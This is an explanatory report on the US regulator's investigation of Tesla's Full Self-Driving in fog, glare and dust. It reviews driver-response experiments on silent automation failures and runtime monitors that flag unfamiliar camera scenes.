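Drivers can see fog, dust and low sun for themselves, but they cannot see that a detector has missed an object. Tesla's position after the Williston crash, that the driver determines the acceptable operating environment, is therefore easier to defend here than in most of the Autopilot crashes. Whatever the dashboard shows, a driver makes a poor choice by entering a dust cloud at full speed while only the software is steering.

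The driver still can't tell how well the cameras are detecting the road. Glare from low sun can impair a camera behind the windscreen while a driver with the visor down sees the road fairly well, and FSD may have driven through the same light without trouble the day before. In 2024 NHTSA suspected that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions. In July 2026 it wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware either that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

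Tesla's publicity makes that ignorance more understandable. In May 2024, NHTSA emailed the company to say that its public statements conflicted with its own manuals, and asked it to revisit them (Krisher, 2024, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive themselves*). In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA lists 15 further examples and asks whether each is accurate. Two are directly about visibility. Tesla's account on X said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk, the chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's website does state, in a footnote in smaller print, that drivers must supervise. NHTSA has not said whether any of the nine drivers had read any of this, so the posts are not evidence of why they crashed.

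### What the update may have changed

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla filed its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection. NHTSA gives these dates but does not claim that the report prompted the work.

Tesla then analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them had it been installed. This claim is weak because it could mean only that the software would have flagged the glare sooner, sounded an alert a second earlier or slowed the car, not necessarily that it would have prevented the crashes. Engineers can replay recorded images through the new software to see whether it raises an alert, but they can't tell from the recording how the driver would have responded.

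The three cases also don't show that the update works a third of the time, because the nine crashes are only the ones that came to light, not a sample of all drives in fog. The other six are more informative because, if Tesla's own analysis found no likely effect in them, the new software would either still have missed the poor visibility or have detected it too late to matter. NHTSA's concern therefore covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

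In March 2026, 21 months after Tesla started work on the update, NHTSA still did not know when the company had released it or which cars had it, and planned to find out which cars were compatible. Without that information, NHTSA could not tell whether a car in a new fog crash had been running the old software or the new. In July it asked Tesla for the size of the training sets, the thresholds, and the counts of correct and false detections for two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The names suggest an old version and its replacement, though NHTSA doesn't define them. It also asked whether each car that crashed had the Ranker.

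In a 2024 update, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who is looking at the road, as Tesla's instructions require, is more likely to notice a chime than a yellow message on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. The change might be defensible if the software had started to flag poor visibility more often, because drivers might have learned to ignore a red message and chime each time. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. NHTSA has not said whether the alert change was part of the same update as the improved detection.

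The agency is also asking Tesla to list every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, along with any trade-offs it observed. If one of those changes made FSD less likely to brake for an indistinct shape in haze, it may also have made the system less likely to react to a real car there.

### Crashes that the records may miss

Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined, but it does not allege that Tesla hid crashes.

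Crash logs are not labelled for fog, so a person watching the video, or software, has to add the label. Searching the logs for trips on which degradation detection reported poor visibility would miss the relevant crashes, those in which it failed to detect the problem. If 20 cars crash in fog and the software registers the fog in eight of them, the search returns those eight and leaves out the other 12. The worse the software is at detecting fog, the fewer fog crashes the company appears to have. NHTSA has not described how Tesla searched. Tesla may have avoided this problem, but it would have needed a source other than the software being investigated, such as weather records, police reports or people reviewing the video of every crash.

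NHTSA seems to have become aware that its crash count could miss failures in which the system gave no warning. Its 2024 definition of a relevant crash mentioned poor visibility that the car had detected or that a consumer alleged. The 2026 definition adds conditions identified in a later assessment, so a crash can be counted even if the car detected nothing and no consumer alleged poor visibility. The agency also now requires FSD to have been engaged within the 15 seconds before the crash, down from 30. A car at 110 km/h covers about 460 metres in 15 seconds, so this change will exclude few crashes, but it would exclude one in which FSD handed back control 20 seconds before impact and the driver never recovered.

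NHTSA lists no owner reports for the engineering analysis (2026). Seven of the nine crashes have report numbers under the standing order, and the agency's table attributes the other two to the manufacturer, so NHTSA seems to have learned of all nine through Tesla. The lack of owner reports is not very surprising, because an owner whose car rear-ended another in low sun may blame the sun and would have no way of knowing that the car should have displayed a message.

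Nine crashes is therefore a minimum. Judging whether that is very few for a fleet of 3.2 million cars, as Tesla could reasonably argue, requires knowing how far people drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones unless Tesla can label them, which brings back the same problem.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

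Many commentators treat the investigation as a verdict on Tesla's decision to drop radar. A camera's view degrades gradually in glare, fog or dust, so Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates the problem when it calls the camera-only system "essentially blind" in those conditions.

Musk has long argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and good enough software should be able to drive too. Cameras also capture colours, lane markings, signs and traffic lights, as the Romanian technology site Playtech notes in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*. Radar can produce errors, including stray reflections and misread objects, and software has to reconcile its data with the camera images. When the two disagree, the car must either brake for something that may not exist or ignore one of its sensors.

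On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also claimed a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from raw light readings, which could preserve detail in bright parts of the image that normal processing would lose. NHTSA has asked Tesla to describe the technique and identify the cars and software versions that use it. Even if it works for glare, it seems unlikely to help as much with fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens.

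Radar can measure distance and relative speed when the camera image is poor. It might well have tracked some of the vehicles that FSD lost or never detected, though NHTSA has published no analysis of this. Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it copes better than cameras with low sun, but thick fog and dust scatter its pulses too. Musk may accept part of the argument for radar, though the evidence is second-hand. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report, relays earlier accounts that Tesla engineers warned him that rain and sun would blind the cameras and that he overruled them. It adds that he later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would work better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

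Most of this dispute is about how well the car senses the road, but better sensing doesn't necessarily make a car better at recognising when its sensors are failing. The Tesla at Williston had both a radar and a camera, but its cruise control would brake for an object it couldn't classify only if both had detected it. Under such a rule, the car doesn't respond when the sensors disagree, even though the disagreement might show that one of them is failing.

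Conversely, a camera-only car whose cameras work poorly in fog could still be reasonably safe if it detected this early, told the driver and slowed down. It might irritate its owner by handing back control on many foggy mornings, but it would not fail without warning.

A second sensor can help with both problems if the designers make use of disagreements between it and the cameras. Suppose the radar measures something large and slow 90 metres ahead while the cameras report an empty lane. The software may not be able to tell which is right, but it can alert the driver because the disagreement is evidence of a possible miss, which cameras alone could not have provided. This also produces more false alerts, since radar picks up bridges and signs too. NHTSA is asking a narrower question, whether the driver gets a timely alert when visibility falls, and for that radar would be useful but is not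 obviously necessary.

In answering the 2024 request, Tesla handed over an internal paper called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA now wants the emails, tests and data behind it. NHTSA says the paper appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the new request focuses the investigation on the removal of radar. The paper's contents are not public, however, and Playtech points out that the title might be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

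### The investigation up to December 2026

Tesla had to answer the 24 requests by 12 August 2026 and ask for any extension at least five business days before that. It faced civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, for failing to respond properly. It could mark its answers as confidential and supply a redacted version for the public. By early December 2026, news coverage had shown no recall, no closure of the case and no public reply from Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes the procedure correctly, but NHTSA can also close an engineering analysis without a recall.

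NHTSA is also running a separate investigation of FSD, which it opened in October 2025 over cars that ran red lights or drove against traffic. That investigation began with 58 incidents and covers these errors regardless of visibility.

More crashes followed in the autumn of 2026. On 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. At the time of the report, investigators had not confirmed his account, and nobody had established whether visibility played a part. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three deaths in crashes for which federal filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged.

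The public versions of such filings contain little information about alerts. A Model X hit a traffic-light pole in Naples, Florida, shortly before midnight on 30 September, killing a passenger. Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or FSD had been engaged. According to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash*, Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road met the system's operating conditions. Sun glare cannot explain a crash at that hour. But when Tesla withholds the software version in a crash that did involve fog or glare, outsiders cannot check whether the car had the updated degradation detection, so they cannot tell whether the update is working.

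## Experiments on drivers whose car fails without a warning

Researchers can make a car fail on purpose, in a simulator or with a safety driver on board, and time the participant's response. When the car began to drift out of its lane, drivers who were watching the road usually corrected it within a second or two, with no alert. Drivers were slower when they had a screen to look at or when the car's motion gave little sign of the failure. Stopped vehicles are hard for drivers because a car that has not detected one keeps going as it would on an empty road, so its motion does not reveal the failure.

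### Attention during passive monitoring

A driver supervising a Level 2 system has very little to do for long stretches but must be ready to act at once. Vigilance, the ability to sustain attention over a long period, declines in manual driving too, but the Department for Transport's review found that it declines more with a Level 2 system switched on. In a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues (2022), which the review describes, drivers had to tell vehicles that had stopped safely from vehicles that had stopped hazardously. With the system on, they got worse at this as the drive went on, and towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that weren't there, whereas in manual driving such false alarms became rarer over time. Eddine and colleagues (2024) found that drivers using a Level 2 system looked away from the road more and were better at recognising the roadside billboards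 afterwards.

Overreliance means leaving the system a task it cannot handle. It differs from a loss of vigilance because an alert driver can overrely on the system as easily as a tired one. In a road study by Morando and colleagues (2021), experienced users shifted their gaze downwards and towards the centre console immediately after they switched the system on. A loss of vigilance would take time to develop, so such an immediate shift looks more like a decision to rely on the system.

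Some studies found that drivers stay attentive when using Level 2 systems. Shutko and colleagues (2018) observed Tesla owners in everyday driving and found that they kept their eyes on the road 89 per cent of the time with Autopilot on. Several road studies in the review found drivers as engaged with a Level 2 system as without one. However, the drivers in those studies had never used such a system before, and novelty may have kept them interested. Real traffic may also hold people's attention more than a simulator does. Most of the studies found little or no difference in workload between Level 2 and manual driving.

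### What the driver has to do, and what an alert saves

Suppose a Level 2 system fails to detect a stopped car ahead. The driver has to look at the road, notice the stopped car, realise that the system will not react, decide whether to brake or steer, and get hands and feet to the controls.

Drivers using Level 2 assistance must first realise that the car won't react, a step that manual driving doesn't have. This is difficult because a working system may also hold its speed for a while after detecting a stopped car, so it can look the same as a failed one for the first few seconds.

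A takeover request shortens the first two steps, because a driver who hears it doesn't need to have been looking at the road or to wonder whether the car is handling the situation. But a driver who looks up from a phone must still find the hazard, choose between braking and steering, and act. An attention alert helps only with noticing, by getting the driver to look back at the road.

In a silent failure, the driver has to take every step without help, and no sound marks the start of the time available to respond.

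### Cars that drift out of their lane

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a phone.) Each driver made two automated drives of about 12 minutes on a simulated motorway, at 70 mph with their hands off the wheel. The automation failed six times in each drive. At every failure, the system switched itself off and offset the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees, which the researchers had chosen because it was hard to notice. There was no takeover request, but an icon on the dashboard changed, so a driver who checked it could find out what had happened. Strictly, these were shutdowns rather than silent failures.

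In one drive, the participants only had to read out words on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also played a touchscreen game in which they had to find the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16 and try to beat a score.

The drivers took back control after all 360 failures. They needed 1.49 seconds on average with the signs alone and 2.18 seconds with the touchscreen game. (One sentence in the paper swaps these averages, but the abstract and conclusions both state that the game slowed drivers down.) Even so, in 50 of the 356 cases with complete data, the centre of the car crossed into the next lane, and 35 of these crossings happened during the drive with the game.

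Drivers also responded faster on curves (1.52 seconds) than on straight sections (2.41 seconds). A car that stops steering on a curve visibly leaves its line almost at once, whereas on a straight section the error takes longer to show. Faster responses did not guarantee safer outcomes, however. Curves accounted for 32 of the 50 lane excursions because a car that stops steering there needs more correction.

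Eye tracking showed that in the ten seconds before a failure, 75 per cent of fixations were on the road ahead in the drive with the signs alone, compared with 34 per cent in the drive with the game. In the two seconds after a failure, the share of fixations on the dashboard area rose from 19 to 33 per cent for drivers without the game. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong and checked whether the system was still on, which is sensible but takes their eyes off the road just as the car starts to drift.

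BMW ran a similar test in real traffic near Phoenix, Arizona, which Witt, Raisch and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. Twenty members of the public drove a car that appeared to offer hands-free Level 2 driving at 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and a switch that made the car drift towards the hard shoulder. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent takeover request and a later one with no alert.

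All 18 drivers whose videos survived steered back into the lane. They reacted in 417 to 1,435 milliseconds, and were significantly faster with the warning. The drift with a warning always came first, so the drivers had reason to be on guard for the one without, and the warning's true benefit may be larger than measured. Drivers began to steer almost as soon as their hands reached the wheel, so they spent very little of their reaction time deciding what to do.

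Drivers performed better in this experiment than in any of the others, but the conditions favoured them. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was attentive, no other vehicle was near and the shoulder was clear. Several cars still put a wheel over the line, and the safety driver sometimes steadied the car after a participant had steered too hard. BMW also had a commercial interest in the results, because it sells this kind of product. The results still show that an attentive driver can catch a sudden drift at motorway speed without an alert.

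In interviews afterwards, eight of the 18 drivers wrongly thought that the system had been responsible for the driving. Four believed that it would always warn them early if they had to intervene, although it had just failed to do so. Most of the eight had never used such a system before. They had still watched the road and reacted quickly, though the test lasted only half an hour and there were strangers in the car.

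### Drivers who expect the car to brake

Drivers can see that something is wrong when the car drifts, but when it fails to slow down for the vehicle in front, they have to judge how long they can safely wait before braking themselves. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) studied this failure to slow down in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, using adaptive cruise control alone, a Level 1 system.

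In a simulator, drivers followed another car at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds behind. The car in front braked, and the adaptive cruise control failed to respond and gave no warning. The researchers compared this with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. In both conditions the driver's foot was off the pedals and the car did not slow down by itself, but drivers using ordinary cruise control knew that it wouldn't. Drivers braked significantly later with the adaptive system. In both conditions they braked sooner when the car in front slowed more sharply.

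The researchers explain the delay with a model of how a driver comes to brake. As the gap closes, the car in front takes up a growing angle θ in the driver's view. Dividing θ by the rate at which it grows gives τ, an estimate of the time left before a collision, so 1/τ rises as the danger does. The driver accumulates evidence A that braking is necessary:

dA/dt = k × (1/τ − 1/τₑ)

Here 1/τₑ is the growth the driver expects to see, and k is how strongly the driver responds to a discrepancy. The driver brakes when A reaches 1. The full model also has terms for random variation and other evidence, which the researchers set to zero for their predictions. With ordinary cruise control, the driver expects no growth, so 1/τₑ is zero. Five earlier experiments, in which a vehicle ahead surprised drivers by braking, gave a best estimate of 2.7 for k.

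The model can account for the delay in two ways. The driver may expect the adaptive system to brake, and so expect the image of the car in front to grow somewhat before the gap settles, in which case only growth beyond that counts as evidence. Alternatively, passive monitoring may lower the driver's arousal, which the model represents with a smaller k of 1.1.

The second version is easy to work through. If the gap is s and the car in front brakes at a constant rate a, the equation gives a braking time of

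t = √[(2s/a) × (1 − e^(−1/k))]

At 100 km/h, a gap of 2.5 seconds is 69 metres. If the car in front brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, the model predicts that a driver with k = 2.7 will brake after 3.5 seconds and a driver with k = 1.1 after 4.9 seconds. At 4.9 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 28 metres and the cars are closing at about 61 km/h. These predictions were made before the experiment, and the real drivers braked sooner than predicted, so the figures illustrate how the delay works but not how long it lasts.

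Once fitted to the data, both versions of the model matched the average delay well. The version based on expectation used exactly the values that described drivers using ordinary cruise control, whereas the other needed a new value of k. This modestly favours the expectation version. If it is right, even a fully alert driver will respond late, because it is reasonable to wait for the car to brake until it becomes clear that it won't.

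Victor and colleagues (2018) found that some drivers crashed with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Louw and colleagues cite this study when discussing overreliance and drivers' mistaken ideas of what the system can do. Such crashes are a problem for any remedy that relies on attention alerts, including Tesla's 2023 recall, because alerts can correct where drivers look but not what they expect the car to do.

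### A motorcycle that the car has not detected

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way driver and system share the steering makes a difference. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep real control of automated systems and remain responsible for them. At Delft University of Technology, 24 participants aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back.

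The simulated car drove along a two-lane country road at a fixed 50 km/h and repeatedly pulled out to overtake slower traffic while there were oncoming vehicles. In every automated trial, it steered across the path of a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle, and would have hit it if the driver had done nothing. A second motorcycle posed no danger, and the researchers varied where the motorcycle in danger appeared so that drivers could not learn where to expect it. Each participant completed eight of these trials, each lasting under two minutes. The participants had no pedals and could only steer.

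Four of the trials used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation steered together all the time and each could sense the other's force through the wheel. The other four used traded control, in which the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over, and gradually resumed once the driver let go. Traded control is closer to a hands-off system.

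Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, by a large margin of 1.33 standard deviations. They also needed less force on the wheel and stayed further from a collision, though their shortest time to impact was only about a third of a standard deviation longer. Some of the gap in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them. They stopped the clock when the driver's steering first opposed the automation's under shared control, but when the driver had gained authority over the wheel under traded control.

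A driver with both hands on a moving steering wheel can feel where the car is about to go and can act without first reaching for the wheel. Shared control therefore shortens the last step, and may also help the driver realise that the car is making a mistake. However, it removes most of the benefit that people buy hands-free driving for.

Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect their performance. Those who reacted later tended to report more control over the car, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest this may be because a later reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like being in control. Participants also rated themselves highly responsible under both arrangements, even though the automation had steered toward a motorcyclist in every trial.

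### A time budget at 72 mph

At 72 mph, a car covers about 32 metres a second, so a driver alerted one second before reaching a hazard is 32 metres from it. With three seconds' warning the distance is 96 metres, and with eight seconds' warning it is 256 metres. After the driver responds, braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes another 85 metres.

The table lists those distances alongside response times from the experiments. It also includes an average response time from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2018), which Louw and colleagues cite, for drivers doing a task that occupied both their eyes and hands. For drivers with no such task, the average was 2.54 seconds. The hazard is a stationary object, and the driver brakes without steering.

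| Response time | Distance before braking | Alert 1 second ahead | Alert 3 seconds ahead | Alert 8 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s (fastest driver, Witt and colleagues) | 13 m | Hits at 102 km/h | Hits at 21 km/h | Stops 157 m short |
| 1.49 s (average watching the road, Louw and colleagues) | 48 m | Hits at 115 km/h | Hits at 76 km/h | Stops 123 m short |
| 2.18 s (average with touchscreen game, Louw and colleagues) | 70 m | Hits at 115 km/h | Hits at 96 km/h | Stops 101 m short |
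| 3.12 s (average with a side task, Zhang and colleagues) | 100 m | Hits at 115 km/h | Hits at 115 km/h | Stops 71 m short |

An impact at 115 km/h means that the driver has not begun to brake. A one-second alert helps only the fastest driver, and only slightly. With a three-second alert, a driver would have to respond within a third of a second to avoid a collision by braking alone, which nobody in these experiments did. Steering can take less room than braking, provided there is an empty lane and the driver has checked it.

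To stop in time from 72 mph, a driver needs notice equal to their response time plus 2.7 seconds. A driver with the average response time of 3.12 seconds needs nearly six seconds' notice, and slower drivers need more.

The times come from different situations, mostly drifts with no obstacle ahead, so the table gives only a rough idea of how drivers would respond to an alert about a stopped car. It still shows why a late alert, such as the one in the 2025 Xiaomi crash in China, can be correct and make no difference. Eight seconds is also the average time the hazard would have been visible in the Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes for which NHTSA had video. In principle, a driver who was looking and knew that the car would not stop had plenty of time to react.

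### Displays of what the car perceives and plans

A display could draw a box around each object the software has detected, or a line along the planned path, so that an attentive driver could compare the drawing with the road. This would avoid the main obstacle to warning about undetected objects, because the system would not have to detect its own misses.

Jung and colleagues (2023) projected the car's planned path onto the windscreen and found that drivers responded better to silent failures. Feierle and colleagues (2021) found that a head-up display could help during malfunctions. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of information in one experiment.

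They recruited 48 drivers in Guangzhou, China, half of them women, with an average age of 27. All owned a car with driver assistance or said they were familiar with it. The simulator had a real cabin on a moving base and a projected view 210 degrees wide. The researchers assigned 12 drivers to each of four conditions:

- no display;
- a perception display, with coloured boxes and labels on detected objects (yellow for signs and traffic lights, blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles);
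- a path display, with a green line showing where the car would go over the next three to five seconds and a shaded area showing its stopping margin;
- both displays together.

Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Every driver went round an urban circuit and met six silent failures, none with a takeover request. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a parked car pulling out. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. During a failure, the perception display was missing the box that should have been there, and the path display could show the green line running straight through the hazard. The drivers had about ten seconds from the first visible sign to the collision.

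The paper reports 186 takeovers and 32 failures to which drivers did not respond, so they missed about one in seven. Six events for each of 48 drivers would make 288, so these figures cover about three-quarters of the events. Drivers were much more likely to take over by day than at night, and when the hazard was in plain view. The type of display had no statistically significant effect on whether they took over.

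The measure of success was also lenient. A takeover counted as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel, and the simulator then paused. On average, takeovers came only 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, so some of these successes might well have ended in crashes.

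Wang and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect through situation awareness. After each event, drivers rated how well they had perceived and understood what was going on and anticipated what came next. Those with the perception display scored 0.61 points higher than those without a display, against an overall average of 5.2. Drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. In a statistical model, all three displays had a significant indirect effect on takeover through awareness, but none had a significant direct effect.

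The drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. Drivers who have just avoided a pedestrian are more likely to feel that they were well aware of the situation than drivers who have just hit one, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can colour such ratings. Success could therefore have raised the awareness ratings, rather than awareness leading to success, in which case the indirect effect is weak evidence about the display. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment also had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized direct effect, so its null result doesn't show that displays are useless.

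Drivers who saw both displays at once rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw the perception display alone. The researchers plausibly suggest that the extra graphics overloaded drivers, but they did not measure workload. They also contradict themselves about driving at night. In the discussion, they describe drivers as more aware after dark, as if they had been more on their guard, but their results show that drivers were less aware.

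The effect on trust is more worrying. Compared with having no display, the path display raised drivers' trust in the system by 15.5 points and the two displays together raised it by 20.8, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. The researchers present this as a benefit, but these drivers had just experienced a system that steered at hazards without warning them. If the path display makes people trust such a system more without making them demonstrably better at catching its mistakes, it could encourage the overreliance it is meant to reduce.

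This would probably help very little if the driver isn't looking at the road. Wang and colleagues describe no side task, so their drivers had every reason to watch the road, and a head-up display is visible only to someone facing the windscreen. In the Leeds experiment, when drivers had a touchscreen game to play, only about a third of their fixations were on the road ahead in the seconds before a failure. A missing box is particularly easy to overlook because it leaves nothing to see, whereas a driver might spot a green line through a pedestrian in a quick glance.

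Displays are better suited to the attentive driver who is waiting for the car to brake. If the display shows no box around the stopped lorry ahead, that driver can stop waiting several seconds earlier. This would work on a real street only if the software reliably drew boxes around everything that matters. If it often leaves out parked cars that pose no danger, drivers will learn to ignore missing boxes.

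### Expected failures and short drives

Almost everyone in these experiments knew that the automation might fail. The Leeds drivers were told that it would fail "with no other warning". The Delft participants read that the system was still in development and might cause collisions, and those in Guangzhou practised on a silent failure before the real ones. Owners get similar cautions in a manual, but then drive for months in a car whose automation rarely fails. None of these participants had time to become complacent. The Leeds drivers met a failure every one to three minutes, and the Delft drivers met one in each trial.

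Drivers also learned quickly. In the Leeds experiment, the average response time fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure in a set of three to 1.57 seconds at the third. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues point out that a researcher can truly surprise each participant only once. To estimate how surprised drivers behave in manual driving, they therefore pooled the first braking event from five experiments, with 132 drivers in total. Average braking times in those experiments ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 seconds, partly because the gap to the car in front and the way that car braked differed so much. Response time depends on the situation as well as the driver, so a figure from one experiment may not apply on another road.

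Simulators could distort the results in either direction. Participants can't be hurt in a simulator, so they may take risks they would avoid on a motorway. Louw and colleagues think the response times they measured were probably shorter than they would be in real life, where drivers don't expect a failure and may be more absorbed in their phones. They also note that real danger might make drivers more alert, and that some manufacturers require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which the experiment did not allow.

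The BMW test did not use a simulator, but it still lasted under an hour and excluded inattentive drivers by design. It supports the manufacturers' claim that a driver who is watching the road can correct a sudden steering error, but it cannot show how many drivers are still watching after a year of commuting, or how they respond when the car approaches a stationary lorry at a steady speed.

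## Software that tries to detect unfamiliar scenes

In the experiments, nothing in the car alerted drivers to the failure, so they had to notice it themselves. Runtime monitors are software intended to do part of that job. They run alongside the perception or planning software and estimate, while the car is moving, how far that software's output can be trusted. Many check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are scenes unlike those in the training data. In simulation, monitors catch many failures several seconds ahead, but at thresholds that would produce far more false alarms than a driver would tolerate. Hardly anything is public about monitors in cars on sale.

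### Why a classifier can be confident about a horse

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class in its list. In many designs a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes always add up to 1. If the only classes are cars, pedestrians and cyclists, those three share all of the probability, even when the camera picks up a horse standing in the lane.

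| | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for the horse | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| e raised to the score | 1.0 | 2.7 | 54.6 |
| Probability | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% |

The classifier labels the horse a cyclist with 94 per cent confidence, which means only that the horse resembles a cyclist much more than it resembles a car or a pedestrian. A real cyclist in good light might score 6, 7 and 10 and get exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

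Designers can add a "none of these" class, or score each class separately so that an unfamiliar object, such as a horse, can get a low score on all of them. The software may then dismiss the horse as background and miss it, instead of confidently mislabelling it.

### SelfOracle, a monitor from 2019

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) described an early monitor called SelfOracle. It is now dated, and the networks it monitored did little more than turn camera images into steering angles, but it shows clearly how this kind of monitor works.

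1. The researchers recorded 124,638 images of normal driving on three simulated tracks in sunshine.
2. They trained an autoencoder on images of this kind. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It becomes good at rebuilding the sort of image it has practised on and remains worse at others.
3. For each image x and its rebuilt version x′, they computed the reconstruction error, the average squared difference over all N pixel values: e = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².
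4. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that are always positive, to the errors from normal driving. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the curve lay above it. In their worked example the average error is 0.038, and a share of 1 per cent puts the threshold at about 0.065.
5. During a drive, SelfOracle averages the last few errors, so that one odd frame does not set it off, and raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

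The main attraction of this approach is that designers don't need examples of crashes, since nobody can collect pictures of hazards they haven't thought of.

For the test, three driving networks each drove the three tracks in normal sunshine and in seven other conditions that added darkness, rain, snow or fog, alone or in combination. The cars drove at up to 30 mph and often left the road or hit something. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the crash. The table gives results for one of the two best autoencoders, with false alarms as a share of the windows in which no crash was coming.

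| Threshold setting | Crashes and road departures predicted | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the 77 per cent detection rate together with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but its results don't support that combination. At the looser setting, SelfOracle raised 1,027 false alarms in altered conditions, along with 405 correct ones.

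SelfOracle's predictions about six seconds ahead were nearly as good as its later ones. Stocco and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the darkness and weather built up gradually and the images looked abnormal long before any crash. SelfOracle was probably measuring how bad the weather was, not predicting which bend the car would leave the road at.

Averaging the error over the whole image also makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose a pedestrian fills 1,000 of the 921,600 pixels in a frame, and the autoencoder rebuilds those pixels with ten times the error of the rest. The average error rises by about 1 per cent, far short of the threshold in the worked example, which is about 70 per cent above the average.

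*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) retested SelfOracle and added drives in normal weather with a faulty driving network. SelfOracle predicted 95 per cent of the failures in extreme weather but only 57 per cent of those caused by faulty networks. The lower figure is not surprising, because a sunny road is familiar to the autoencoder however badly the driving network steers.

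### Other ways to measure doubt

Reconstruction error is one of four common approaches. The simplest alternative uses the classifier's own scores. A monitor can flag any object whose highest probability is low, but that would not flag the horse. The energy score keeps the information that softmax throws away:

E = −log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

E is −4.1 for the horse and −10.1 for the real cyclist. A threshold between these values would separate the two even though their probabilities are identical.

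Another family measures distance in feature space. Inside a perception network, each image becomes a list of numbers h, its features. If μ is the average of these lists over the training images and Σ (here a matrix, not a sum) describes how the features vary together, the distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Some monitors measure how far an image lies from the average of the training images, adjusting for how much each feature varies. Others measure the distance to the nearest training images, which works better when the training data fall into several clusters, such as city streets and motorways.

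The last family looks for disagreement. Several networks trained from different random starting points process the same image, and the monitor computes the variance of their N outputs:

σ² = (1/N) Σₙ (yₙ − ȳ)²

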